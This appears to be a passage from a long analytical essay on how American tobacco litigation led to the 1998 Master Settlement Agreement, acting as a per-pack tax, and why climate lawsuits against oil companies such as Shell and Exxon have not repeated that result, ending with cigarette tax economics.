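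The industry's lawyers had long understood the danger that addiction posed to their defence. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo in which the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, warned that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker in the first injury case in which a court admitted the stolen papers.

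### A plaintiff that had never smoked

Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, sued the cigarette makers in May 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public programme that pays for poor people's health care. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had accepted the risk of smoking. The state's case was also simpler to prove, because it could use statistics to estimate how much smoking added to its costs, while an individual smoker had to prove that cigarettes had caused a particular tumour.

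The states' legal theory was shaky. A judge in Indiana dismissed that state's suit because its losses were "derivative and too remote", meaning that smokers had suffered the injury and the state had only paid for it. Other judges threw out Idaho's case and the Medicaid part of Washington's. *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco* (Derthick 2001) shows that the two states the companies feared most had found ways around such problems.

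In Mississippi, Moore's partner, the lawyer Richard Scruggs, paid for a poll of possible jurors in four counties. When it suggested that the state would lose, he had the pollster repeat it without people who disliked lawsuits in general, and the result was the same. Moore and Scruggs therefore filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides cases without a jury. The judge refused the companies' requests for a jury and for a different court.

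He also stopped them from arguing that smoking saved the state money. The economist Kip Viscusi had estimated that each pack added 58 cents to the nation's medical costs but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing-home care, because smokers die younger. With smaller items included, the net public saving was 32 cents a pack. Mississippi's lawyers called this kind of argument "ghoulish" before the companies had made it. Viscusi's sums may be right, but they count an early death as a saving and leave out what the smoker lost.

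In 1994 Florida's legislature abolished the assumption of risk defense, which held that smokers had accepted the danger, in suits by the state to recover Medicaid costs. It also allowed the state to prove cause and damages with statistics. Plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted the text, and legislators attached it to an obscure bill and passed it without debate. The governor then limited it to tobacco companies and sellers of illegal drugs. Florida's supreme court upheld the law by four votes to three.

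Private lawyers who had grown rich from suits over asbestos and breast implants financed the cases in return for a share of the proceeds, so the attorneys general did not need their legislatures to pay for them. By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi in suing the cigarette makers.

### Liggett breaks ranks

The companies depended on each other's silence, because each held documents that could damage the rest. Liggett had the least reason to keep quiet. It sold about 2 per cent of American cigarettes and barely broke even, and its parent, Brooke Group, was heavily in debt. Bennett LeBow, who ran Brooke Group and owned more than half of it, could gain a great deal if Liggett's legal problems went away, while most of the loss would fall on lenders if the company collapsed.

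In March 1996 LeBow settled with five states and with the lawyers in a national class action on behalf of smokers. Liggett promised the smokers 5 per cent of its pre-tax profit for 25 years, which the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit* put at about $550,000 a year, based on the previous year's figures. LeBow was also trying to take over RJR Nabisco, and he wanted its shareholders to see that a tobacco company could settle cheaply. They voted against him a month later.

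Plaintiffs accepted a small settlement from Brooke Group because they hoped investors would press the larger companies to settle too, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). Over the next two days, the other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in market value, while Brooke Group gained $30 million.

LeBow went much further in March 1997, when he settled with 22 states. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry marketed to minors. It also agreed to hand over documents and help the states sue its rivals. The Irish Times' *Tobacco group breaks ranks* quoted Arizona's attorney general as saying that Liggett was "turning state's evidence". Liggett paid $25 million at once and promised a quarter of its pre-tax profit for 25 years, but Frontline's *1996* points out that the company had made a loss the year before, when a quarter of its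 profit would have been nothing. The other companies went to court to keep the documents sealed.

In Luders's terms, Liggett conceded because its concession cost was low and its disruption cost was very high, since one lost state case could have bankrupted it. It gave up secrets and a little money without promising to sell fewer cigarettes. The demand that threatened it came from courts, which fits the hypothesis.

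### The national deal that Congress changed

The remaining companies began to negotiate after Liggett settled separately for the second time, with Mississippi's trial only months away. On 20 June 1997 they and the attorneys general announced a national deal. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they would get what they wanted most, a ban on class actions and a limit of $5 billion a year on awards to individual smokers. Only Congress could limit the lawsuits and give the FDA this authority, so the deal had to become law.

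While Congress considered the proposed national settlement, four states whose cases were well advanced settled on their own. Mississippi got $3.6 billion (more than it had sued for), Florida $11.3 billion, Texas $15.3 billion and Minnesota $6.6 billion. Minnesota settled in May 1998, before its trial had finished.

Senator John McCain rewrote the national deal to satisfy its critics in the tobacco-control movement, led by former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA head David Kessler. The price rose to $516 billion, and late drafts dropped the companies' legal protection. R. J. Reynolds withdrew its support in April 1998, and other companies followed. The industry paid for a large advertising campaign against the bill, and the Senate then shelved it.

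The attorneys general and the companies began new talks in private and reached an agreement that did not need an act of Congress. Most of the states still in the negotiations had weak cases or had never sued, so they were glad to settle. Derthick points out that the companies would raise prices nationwide to pay for the first settlements, so smokers in every state would be paying. An attorney general who stayed out would get none of that money back for the state's smokers. Six states that had never sued signed the agreement.

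| | National deal, June 1997 | McCain's bill, 1998 | Master Settlement Agreement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments over 25 years** | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion, plus $36.8 billion to the four states that settled alone |
| **Cost per pack** | 62 cents | $1.10 | 33 cents, or 40 with the four states |
| **FDA regulation** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Protection from smokers' suits** | No class actions, and a yearly cap on awards | Removed in late drafts | None |

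The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* gives the costs per pack for the first two. Viscusi and Hersch (2010) calculated the cost per pack for the Master Settlement Agreement in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*.

### What the companies signed

Payments under the agreement have no end date, and the $206 billion covers only the first 25 years. About $7 billion more went mainly to enforcement, anti-smoking education and a new foundation, which ran the "truth" campaign aimed at young people.

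The companies agreed to stop targeting young people and gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on public transport, branded clothing, and paid product placement in films. R. J. Reynolds had retired its cartoon camel, Joe Camel, a year earlier. The agreement limited sponsorship and closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, the successor to the research committee the companies had founded in 1954. It also barred the companies from lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking.

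Minnesota's settlement had already made the industry release millions of pages of internal documents, and the Master Settlement Agreement required the companies to put documents online and keep adding more until 2010. The public archive now holds more than 14 million documents. Later plaintiffs could start with evidence that earlier plaintiffs had spent years trying to obtain.

In exchange, the states dropped their claims for past costs. Smokers could still sue, individually or in class actions. A Florida jury awarded a class of smokers $145 billion in punitive damages in 2000, and a California jury awarded one smoker $28 billion in 2002. Courts threw out the first award and cut the second to $13.8 million. But the Florida Supreme Court let members of the class sue separately and rely on the first jury's findings about the companies' conduct. Richard Daynard, who heads the Tobacco Products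 Liability Project, an anti-smoking group at Northeastern University, estimates that smokers win about two-thirds of those cases.

### How the payments work like a tax

Suppose a cigarette maker that sells 10 billion packs a year must pay the states $4 billion. If the sum is fixed, the company can't recover it by raising its price, because it already charges the price that earns it the most and a rise would send customers to its rivals. The shareholders therefore bear the loss. If the company instead owes 40 cents for each pack it sells, every pack costs 40 cents more to supply. When its rivals owe the same amount per pack, the companies can all raise their prices without losing many customers to each other.

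The Master Settlement Agreement works in the second way, because the yearly payment shrinks when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. From 2004 the payment was $8 billion, or 33 cents a pack at the roughly 24 billion packs the companies sold each year before the deal. The four separate settlements bring the total to 40 cents a pack.

In *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon compared that cost with what smokers paid. Most of the price rise came in the month after the companies signed.

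| Change per pack, 1998 to 1999 | Cents |
|---|---|
| **Rise in the price** | 73 |
| **Extra coupons and promotions for smokers** | −9 |
| **Payments to the states** | −40 |
| **Left over** | 24 |

Smokers paid the whole 40 cents and 24 cents more. Some of the extra 24 cents went to shops, wholesalers and states that raised their cigarette taxes at about the same time, as California did, but the manufacturers could easily still have gained.

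American sales fell from 452 billion cigarettes in 1998 to 408 billion in 1999, a loss of 2.2 billion packs. An extra 24 cents on each of the 20.4 billion packs still sold comes to $4.9 billion. The companies would have lost money overall only if they had been earning more than $2.20 on each lost pack, which had sold for about $2.18. Even if they kept only half of the 24 cents, they would have lost money only if they had been earning more than $1.10 on a pack whose price included 63 cents of tax.

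Altria could not afford to make this cut of about a tenth alone, but the cut probably cost the large manufacturers nothing when they all faced the same charge on the same day. In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) had already criticised the 1997 version of the deal for in effect helping the companies to collude. They estimated that it would cost the companies about $1 billion a year and bring governments about $13 billion, with smokers paying the difference.

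### Who bore the cost

Sloan and colleagues concluded that the agreement "did no major harm to the companies". An investment in tobacco shares grew by 82 per cent between the end of 1998 and the end of 2002, while one in comparable industries, such as food and beer, grew by 10 per cent and the wider stock market fell. Profits from American cigarette sales recovered to pre-1997 levels. They were above the earlier trend, but not significantly above the 1990 to 1998 average.

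Dahiya and Yermack describe the same lawsuits as "massive wealth destruction". In the period they studied, August 1995 to September 1999, Philip Morris shares returned 71 per cent and RJR Nabisco's 28 per cent, while the S&P 500 returned 128 per cent. The shares lagged the market while investors feared the courts, and gained once the settlement had removed part of that fear. The stock market crash that began in 2000 also made steady businesses like cigarettes more attractive, so the later gains are weak evidence that the settlement helped. The profits and the price rise are better evidence that it did little harm.

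From 1990 to 2002, tobacco shares beat the S&P 500, although Reynolds did much worse than the index. Brooke Group did best. Its favourable early settlements would have let its subsidiary Liggett undercut rivals, and the states would not sign a national agreement until Brooke gave up those terms. Philip Morris therefore paid Brooke $300 million for three small brands with a combined 0.18 per cent of the market.

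Smokers paid most of the money, but some also quit or smoked less. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the 40-cent charge raised the price by 18.4 per cent, which should reduce sales by 7 to 13 per cent. Sales fell by just under 10 per cent in 1999, in the middle of that range, though they had already been declining. Viscusi and Hersch also cite an estimate that the agreement reduced smoking by 13 per cent among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5 per cent among older adults.

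The marketing limits had a less certain effect. After adjusting for inflation, the companies' marketing spending rose from about $8 billion in 1998 to about $13 billion in 2005, after the agreement. Nearly all of the 2005 total went on discounts. Spending on advertising and similar promotion fell from about $1.9 billion to less than $0.8 billion over the same period, and spending on outdoor advertising almost vanished. However, Sloan and colleagues found that spending on everything except discounts and coupons was already falling before the agreement, and by 2001 it was close to the level expected from the earlier trend.

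These results support the hypothesis but change the explanation. Lawsuits pushed the companies into a deal that reduced sales, something no private campaign had managed. But the companies agreed largely because the deal charged their rivals the same amount and so cost them little. They also accepted outside control of their advertising, which they had resisted for decades.

### The states' share and the new competitors

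The settlement gave state governments a financial stake in the industry they had sued. Many states wanted the money sooner, so they sold bonds that they would repay from future settlement payments, raising about $16 billion between 2000 and 2005. The safety of those bonds depended on the financial health of the cigarette companies.

In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its marketing of "light" cigarettes, and the company had to put up $12 billion before it could appeal. It warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Bonds backed by those payments lost a fifth of their value, California cancelled a planned bond sale, and New York could sell its bonds only by promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. Attorneys general from more than thirty states asked the Illinois court to let the company put up less. The state's supreme court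 later overturned the judgment.

The states' dependence on the settlement was limited, since the payments made up less than 1 per cent of revenue in every state except Mississippi. All but five states raised their cigarette taxes between 1998 and 2008, 20 of them by a dollar or more. These increases reduced the sales that their settlement income depended on, but the states seemed willing to shrink the industry when they could collect the tax themselves.

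The states spent little of the settlement money on reducing smoking. Between 2000 and 2005 they put 3.5 per cent of it into tobacco control and 22.9 per cent into budget shortfalls. Tennessee put all of its share into general revenue, and Kentucky planned to spend half of its share on helping tobacco farmers. The money came without conditions, so the states broke no rule, but they had justified their suits by the harm smoking did.

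The companies also wanted protection from manufacturers that had not signed, because a new company that owed nothing could have undercut them by 40 cents a pack. The agreement therefore encouraged every state to pass a law making nonsigners pay a similar amount for each cigarette into a reserve against future lawsuits. A company could get the money back after 25 years if it had done nothing wrong. Viscusi and Hersch object that a company founded after 1998 could not have deceived smokers in the 1960s, and that it would have to pay the same charge even if it invented a completely safe cigarette.

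The protection did not work very well. Philip Morris kept about 49 per cent of the market between 1998 and 2005, but the smallest manufacturers, most of which sold cheap brands, grew from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Some of that growth came from brands the large companies had sold off. High prices had made smokers more interested in cheap cigarettes, and the large companies could discourage new competitors but not stop them.

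### What the movement contributed

Daynard founded the Tobacco Products Liability Project in the mid-1980s and argued that lawsuits could force up cigarette prices and expose the companies' documents even before smokers won in court. Both eventually happened. Other campaigners publicised the leaked documents, and Glantz's university made them available to anyone.

But the movement did not have the money or lawyers to bring the state suits. Derthick credits the idea to private lawyers, one of whom approached Moore. Mississippi's private lawyers alone earned $1.43 billion in fees. Derthick finds no sign that voters were demanding the suits. In five polls taken in 1997, between 64 and 76 per cent of respondents said that smokers were mainly to blame for their own illnesses. Two of the attorneys general who had fought hardest, in Minnesota and Massachusetts, lost elections for governor in 1998.

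Derthick disapproves of the suits, which she thinks bypassed elected legislatures, and she may give the campaigners too little credit. Thirty years of health warnings and smoking restrictions had made cigarettes easier to attack, and she accepts that the public had become more hostile to the companies by the end of the 1990s. But the poll that made Moore avoid a jury supports her view, because campaigners had not yet convinced ordinary people in Mississippi that the companies should pay.

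The movement had more direct influence when it rejected the 1997 deal. Some campaigners had supported the deal, and Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had helped to negotiate it, but Koop and Kessler thought it was too generous to the industry. Their side won the argument in the Senate, but no law passed. The Master Settlement Agreement cost smokers 22 cents a pack less than the 1997 deal would have, about a tenth of the price of a pack. By the usual estimate of how smokers respond to prices, they bought roughly 4 per cent more cigarettes as a result. The agreement also left out regulation by the FDA, which Congress did not authorise until 2009. However, smokers kept their right to bring class actions and to win unlimited awards, and their later cases have cost the companies a lot of money.

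### The racketeering judgment

The federal government filed its own suit in September 1999 under RICO, a 1970 racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime but that also covers businesses that commit fraud repeatedly. The government asked for $280 billion in past profits. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that judges in civil RICO cases could only prevent future violations, so the government could not claim the money.

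In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, who is not related to the former FDA head, found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, the supposed benefits of light cigarettes and their own marketing to young people. She barred them from using words such as "light" and "low tar", ordered them to publish corrections, and extended their duty to release documents. She imposed nothing on Liggett, which had broken with the others years before.

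The higher courts upheld most of the judgment. The companies contested the wording of the corrections for so long that the first ones did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017. Judge Kessler had found that almost the entire industry committed fraud, but there is little sign that her judgment reduced sales. The settlement, in which the companies admitted no wrongdoing, had reduced sales by making every pack more expensive.

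## Why climate lawsuits have not repeated the tobacco result

The national tobacco settlement came four and a half years after Mississippi sued the cigarette makers. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018, and eight years later the two sides were still arguing about whether the case could go to trial.

Some climate lawsuits against companies ask a judge to order emissions cuts, which for an oil company can come close to a demand that it sell less. Others, including Boulder's, seek money from companies that allegedly misled the public about their products, and these borrow heavily from the tobacco cases.

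### A court orders Shell to cut

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell in 2019 together with six other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals. They wanted Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030, or failing that by 35 or 25 per cent.

No Dutch statute set such a target for a company. The claimants relied on a general rule that makes it unlawful for a person or firm to breach unwritten standards of proper conduct. In the rule's best-known case, a delivery worker left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a man fell through it. In May 2021 the district court applied the rule to Shell's emissions. According to The Hague District Court's *Royal Dutch Shell must reduce CO2 emissions*, the judges based the standard on the facts, human rights and widespread international consensus, and ordered the full 45 per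 cent cut. They did not think Shell was already in breach, but they expected it to be because its climate policy was vague and full of caveats.

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from their own operations, scope 2 from the energy they buy, and scope 3 from their suppliers and customers, including the drivers who burn their petrol. The claimants put scopes 1 and 2 at 5 per cent of Shell's total, so cutting those by 45 per cent would lower the total by about 2 per cent. Nearly all of any larger reduction had to come from scope 3, where the order only required Shell to make serious efforts. Shell could choose its own methods, but it could hardly cut its customers' emissions by close to 45 per cent without selling them less oil and gas.

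The order applied at once, although Shell appealed. Five months later the company set a target of halving its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2016 levels by 2030. Its oil production fell by 20 per cent and its gas production by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023, according to the appeal judgment (The Hague Court of Appeal, 2024). But in June 2023, while the order was still in force, Shell decided to hold oil output steady. It also planned to sell 20 to 30 per cent more liquefied natural gas by 2030, and to spend about $100 billion on oil and gas production between 2023 and 2030, more than half of it on fields that were not yet producing.

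While the order stood, Shell offered a change to its own operations that did not reduce its sales. This counts against the hypothesis that legal force makes firms sell less, but it is not a strong test because the deadline was seven years away and Shell hoped to win its appeal.

### Why the appeal court withdrew the order

In November 2024 the appeal court overturned the order, although it agreed with much of the claimants' reasoning. It held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and that companies like Shell have a duty to limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it. The judges rejected Shell's argument that only lawmakers could weigh the interests involved, because neither the Dutch nor the European legislature had declared that complying with existing climate rules was enough.

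But the judges would not set a percentage for the duty. European law requires large companies to buy emission permits and publish transition plans, and does not specify how much any single company must cut. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) summarises why the judges refused to set a percentage for scope 3. The 45 per cent figure is a global average, different countries and industries must cut emissions at different speeds, and there is no agreed figure for oil and gas. For scopes 1 and 2, Shell was already on course to meet its own target.

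The judges also thought an order would not work, because other companies could take over Shell's business of buying and reselling oil and gas. Rivals posed the same problem in the cigarette and oil examples, but here it served as a legal defence. Shell sells far more fuel than it pumps. If it stopped handling a cargo of someone else's oil, another trader would deliver it and the same drivers would burn it.

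Leaving a barrel in the ground is different because someone has to produce a replacement, usually at a higher cost, and some customers will not pay the higher price. The appeal court treated the two separately. It found it plausible that meeting the climate goals would require limiting fossil fuel supply, and said Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty, but it did not have to decide that point.

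Milieudefensie acted on this hint in April 2026, when it filed a second suit asking a court to stop Shell from opening new oil and gas fields. This demand directly targets how much oil and gas Shell produces. According to taz's *Klimaklage in den Niederlanden*, Shell has stakes in 700 undeveloped fields, and Milieudefensie and the campaign group Global Witness estimate that leaving them undeveloped would avoid 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about an eighth of the world's emissions in 2026, before allowing for rivals who would pump more.

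Shell says in *Klimaatzaak* (2026) that the new suit repeats arguments the appeal court has already rejected. Milieudefensie accuses Shell of contradicting itself. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Shell claims both that an order would endanger energy supplies and that it would achieve nothing because others would supply the oil. Both claims could be partly true if rivals replaced most of the oil at a higher price, but then neither would be fully true. Milieudefensie adds that a French court recently rejected TotalEnergies' claim that an order would be useless.

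The first suit is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. According to Milieudefensie (2026), this is the first time any country's highest court has considered whether a company has a civil-law duty to cut emissions. At the hearing on 22 May 2026, Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal court had used a broad standard to find the duty and a much narrower one to decide what the duty required. He also wants judges to choose a figure from the range scientists suggest, as they did in an earlier case brought by the Dutch foundation Urgenda. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an order that the Dutch state cut emissions by 25 per cent, the bottom of a 25 to 40 per cent range. But scientists had worked out that range for industrialised countries, and no range for oil companies is as widely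 accepted.

Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast an opinion from the Supreme Court's independent adviser, the Advocate General, in late 2026 or early 2027 and a judgment in the middle of 2027. If the court sides with Milieudefensie, it may send the case to another appeal court, which would leave little time before 2030.

### Can a city sue over the world's emissions?

The American suits ask for money. Honolulu wants oil companies to pay for flooding, erosion and lost beaches. Boulder wants Exxon and Suncor to cover part of what it spends on repairs, emergencies and public health as the climate warms. According to Reuters, in *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026), Boulder accuses the two companies of misleading the public about their products' role in climate change while profiting from unchecked sales, and they deny wrongdoing.

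Emphasising deception has a legal purpose. Rose Cipollone's case showed that federal law can block a complaint about a product and still allow one about lies.

Exxon and Suncor first tried to move Boulder's case to federal court, and failed when the Supreme Court declined to step in in 2023. They then argued that federal law displaces the claims altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption. Their argument has three parts:

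- Since 1972 the Supreme Court has treated pollution that crosses state lines as a matter for federal law.
- In 1987 it held that Vermont landowners could sue a New York paper mill for polluting their lake only under New York law. The companies say this applies to Boulder, since nearly all the emissions that harm it come from outside Colorado.
- In 2011 it held that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, had replaced the older judge-made federal law under which states used to sue polluters. That closes the federal route as well.

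If all three hold, nobody can sue over greenhouse gases the way Boulder wants to. Boulder replies that it isn't trying to control emissions anywhere. Its lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the Clean Air Act caps pollution from particular sources and does not stop states from passing laws that happen to make fossil fuels more expensive. The supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado both let the suits go ahead. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal in Honolulu's case, but in February 2026 it agreed to hear their appeal in Boulder's.

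The Trump administration supports the companies, arguing that climate pollution belongs to federal law even as it gives up the federal rules. Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its power to regulate them. Congress can in principle claim a subject and then leave it unregulated, but giving up the federal rules weakens the practical case for keeping states out.

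The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited four earlier decisions that he thought settled the question in the companies' favour. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) reports that Justices Thomas, Sotomayor and Jackson questioned whether the Colorado ruling was final enough to review. Woodruff (2026), in *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*, thought the conservative majority seemed broadly sympathetic to the companies, but Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026) found scepticism of their bid across the court.

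Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in other oil companies, withdrew from the case, so the court could split four to four. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place, and Boulder could continue towards trial. A broad ruling for the companies could cripple most similar suits. The court will probably not decide before spring 2027.

Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that some of the liberal justices asked whether making companies pay for deceptive marketing would have the same effect as ordering them to cut emissions. The economic effect would mostly be different, because damages for past sales are a fixed sum that a company owes however much oil it sells next year. They give it no reason to sell less unless it expects each new barrel to add to future damages. Boulder's suit therefore restricts the oil business less than the companies claim,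 and it would do little for a movement that wants them to pump less.

### Sending the bill by statute

Vermont passed a law in May 2024 that lets it charge fossil-fuel companies for climate damage without proving deception in court, and New York passed a similar one that December. Both states took the idea from Superfund, the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The laws cover companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, counted since 1995 in Vermont and since 2000 in New York. Vermont left officials to calculate the cost, while New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years. The laws resemble Florida's 1994 statute, which changed the rules so that the state could win against cigarette makers.

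Each company's share of New York's charge depends on past emissions, so selling less would not reduce its bill, whereas the cigarette settlement charged for every pack. New York's charge is also small next to the oil market. Spread over the roughly 7.3 billion barrels that Americans use in a year, the annual $3 billion comes to about 40 cents a barrel, or a cent on a gallon of petrol. If every state charged as much per resident, the total would be about $51 billion a year, or $7 a barrel. If the states charged this on current sales, it would add 10 per cent to the price of a $70 barrel, compared with the 18 per cent that the tobacco settlements added to the price of a pack.

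The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, sued Vermont within months. A group of 22 states led by West Virginia sued New York in February 2025, and the Justice Department sued both states that May. The challengers argue that the laws reach far beyond each state's borders and into matters that federal law covers. A broad victory for the companies in Boulder's case would therefore also make these laws harder to defend.

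The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between countries, concluded unanimously in a July 2025 advisory opinion that every state must use its best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so, for example by licensing new exploration or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. The judges accepted that tracing climate damage to one source is harder than tracing local pollution, but not impossible, and held that a country cannot escape responsibility because others emitted too.

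The opinion isn't binding and imposes no direct duties on Exxon or Shell. It could still matter in the Netherlands, where judges use international sources like this one to interpret the unwritten standard of care. It is much less relevant to American courts deciding how far the Clean Air Act reaches.

### Where the tobacco route breaks off

| | Cigarette suits, 1994–1998 | American climate suits, October 2026 |
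|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff** | Most states | Dozens of cities, counties and states |
| **Traceable cost** | Treating smokers under Medicaid | Part of the cost of floods, fires and heat |
| **Defendants' share** | A few firms sold nearly every cigarette | A few per cent each, at most |
| **Internal documents** | Leaked, then released through the courts | Some public, few from lawsuits |
| **Firm that broke ranks** | Liggett | None known |
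| **Political will** | Attorneys general of both parties | Split by party, federal government opposed |

The type of plaintiff is the easiest part of the tobacco litigation for climate lawsuits to match. A government that pays for damage avoids the defence that it accepted the risk. Justice Elena Kagan called the climate suits "Chapter 3" after those against tobacco and opioid makers. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that smokers had been injured quite directly. But the states that sued tobacco companies weren't smokers either, which is why Indiana's claim failed. Most states got their money because they settled before an appeal court could rule on whether such indirect claims were valid.

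Boulder must prove more causal links than the states did with their Medicaid statistics. It must show how much warming worsened a particular fire or drought, and how much the companies' deception added to the warming. The second link is weaker. Smokers became ill from cigarettes they had bought themselves, but Boulder's climate depends on fuel burned all over the world, mostly by people who never saw an Exxon advertisement in Colorado.

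Scientists are getting better at establishing the first link, but judges can still find the evidence insufficient. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that such a company could in principle be liable. But he lost because he could not prove that his house would be in substantial danger over the next thirty years, as Burgers explains in *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*.

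Lliuya asked RWE to pay only in proportion to its share of historical emissions, which was under half of one per cent. Brazil's federal prosecutors used the same method when they sued Shell's Brazilian subsidiary in October 2026 over the 2024 floods in Rio Grande do Sul, which killed 183 people. Exame's *Shell é alvo de ação de R$ 541 milhões por impacto climático* (2026) reports that they attribute 2 per cent of the world's historical emissions to Shell's parent company and want R$541 million, or about $108 million. A court might award that much, but Shell could pay it without changing its business. The Master Settlement Agreement raised cigarette prices because it covered nearly the whole market. An equivalent for oil would have to either include companies that American states cannot easily sue, such as Saudi Aramco, or impose a charge on every barrel sold in the United States, whoever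 produced it.

Climate lawsuits could still bring out more internal documents. Researchers have already used Exxon's own papers to show that its scientists predicted global warming accurately while the company cast doubt on it in public. But Boulder's case has not reached a jury, and most of what the companies hold would come out only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. If the Supreme Court sends the case back to Colorado, discovery there may matter more than any damages, because later plaintiffs could use the documents, as smokers did in the tobacco lawsuits.

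Climate lawsuits have less political support than the tobacco suits had. Most states sued the tobacco companies within three years of Mississippi's suit, some of them under Republican attorneys general. Counts of the climate suits range from more than 30 to nearly 60, but cities and counties filed many of them, and 22 states have gone to court to defend the industry against New York. The federal government, which sued the cigarette companies in 1999, now argues for the oil companies. A later administration could change sides, but if the Supreme Court rules against Boulder, the plaintiffs would probably need Congress to change the law.

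A small or heavily indebted oil company might one day do as Liggett did and hand over its files in return for a cheap settlement. It has little reason to do so while the larger companies may still persuade the Supreme Court to end most of the cases before any jury hears one.

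## What taxes, bans and regulators did, and why some firms asked for them

Judges have hesitated to limit how much oil Shell may sell, but legislatures have spent decades making cigarettes more expensive and restricting where people can smoke. The share of American adults who smoke halved between 1965 and 2005, from 42 to 21 per cent. Rabin's *Tobacco Control Strategies* (2008) attributes most of the decline to health information, smoke-free rules and taxes, and less of it to lawsuits and advertising limits.

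### A dollar more a pack

The price elasticity of tobacco is the percentage change in sales for each 1 per cent rise in price. Burton, Sharpe and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food*, pooled earlier reviews and found that a 10 per cent price rise went with a median fall of 5.4 per cent in tobacco sales. That median comes from only four estimates, two of them for cigars and hand-rolling tobacco, whose buyers react more strongly to price. The other two put the elasticity of tobacco in general at −0.31 in the short run and −0.43 in the long run. Most of the studies behind them come from middle-income countries, but the long-run figure is close to the American estimate used earlier.

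Suppose Congress adds $1 to the tax on an $8 pack and shops pass all of it on. The price rises by 12.5 per cent, so with a long-run elasticity of 0.43, sales eventually fall by about 5.4 per cent. In a market of 7.5 billion packs, that is 0.4 billion fewer. Smokers would cut back just as much if manufacturers raised the price by $1, but the manufacturers would receive the extra money instead of the government. The calculations below assume that a pack already carries about $3 in federal and state taxes, and that every manufacturer loses $4.80 of profit on each unsold pack, the figure Altria reported.

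| Yearly change | Congress adds a $1 tax | Manufacturers raise the price by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Packs sold** | 0.4 billion fewer | 0.4 billion fewer |
| **Governments** | gain $5.9 billion | lose $1.2 billion |
| **Manufacturers** | lose $1.9 billion | gain $5.2 billion |

Manufacturers have more reason to fight a tax than to fight a fall in smoking caused by their own price rises, partly because each tax rise uses up some of the price increase that smokers will tolerate. When Congress raised the federal tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack in April 2009, manufacturers raised prices too, and sales fell by about a tenth that year. The recession and the long-term decline in smoking explain part of the drop.

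The usual objection to cigarette taxes is that they take a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich one's. Burton and colleagues found that poorer people generally cut back more when prices rise, so they gain more in health. *Projecting the impact of strengthened tobacco control policy on disparities*, a model of a $1.50 tax rise in American states with high smoking rates, assumes that people near or below the poverty line respond about two and a half times as strongly as others.

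Governments also have money at stake. *Reducing tobacco supplier profits and pricing power* models a tax rise in England combined with a cap on manufacturers' prices. If smokers respond as strongly as the British tax authority assumes, tobacco tax receipts fall by at least £1.1 billion over five years, because the lost sales outweigh the higher tax on each pack. The model's main version assumes a weaker response.

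### Smoke-free rooms

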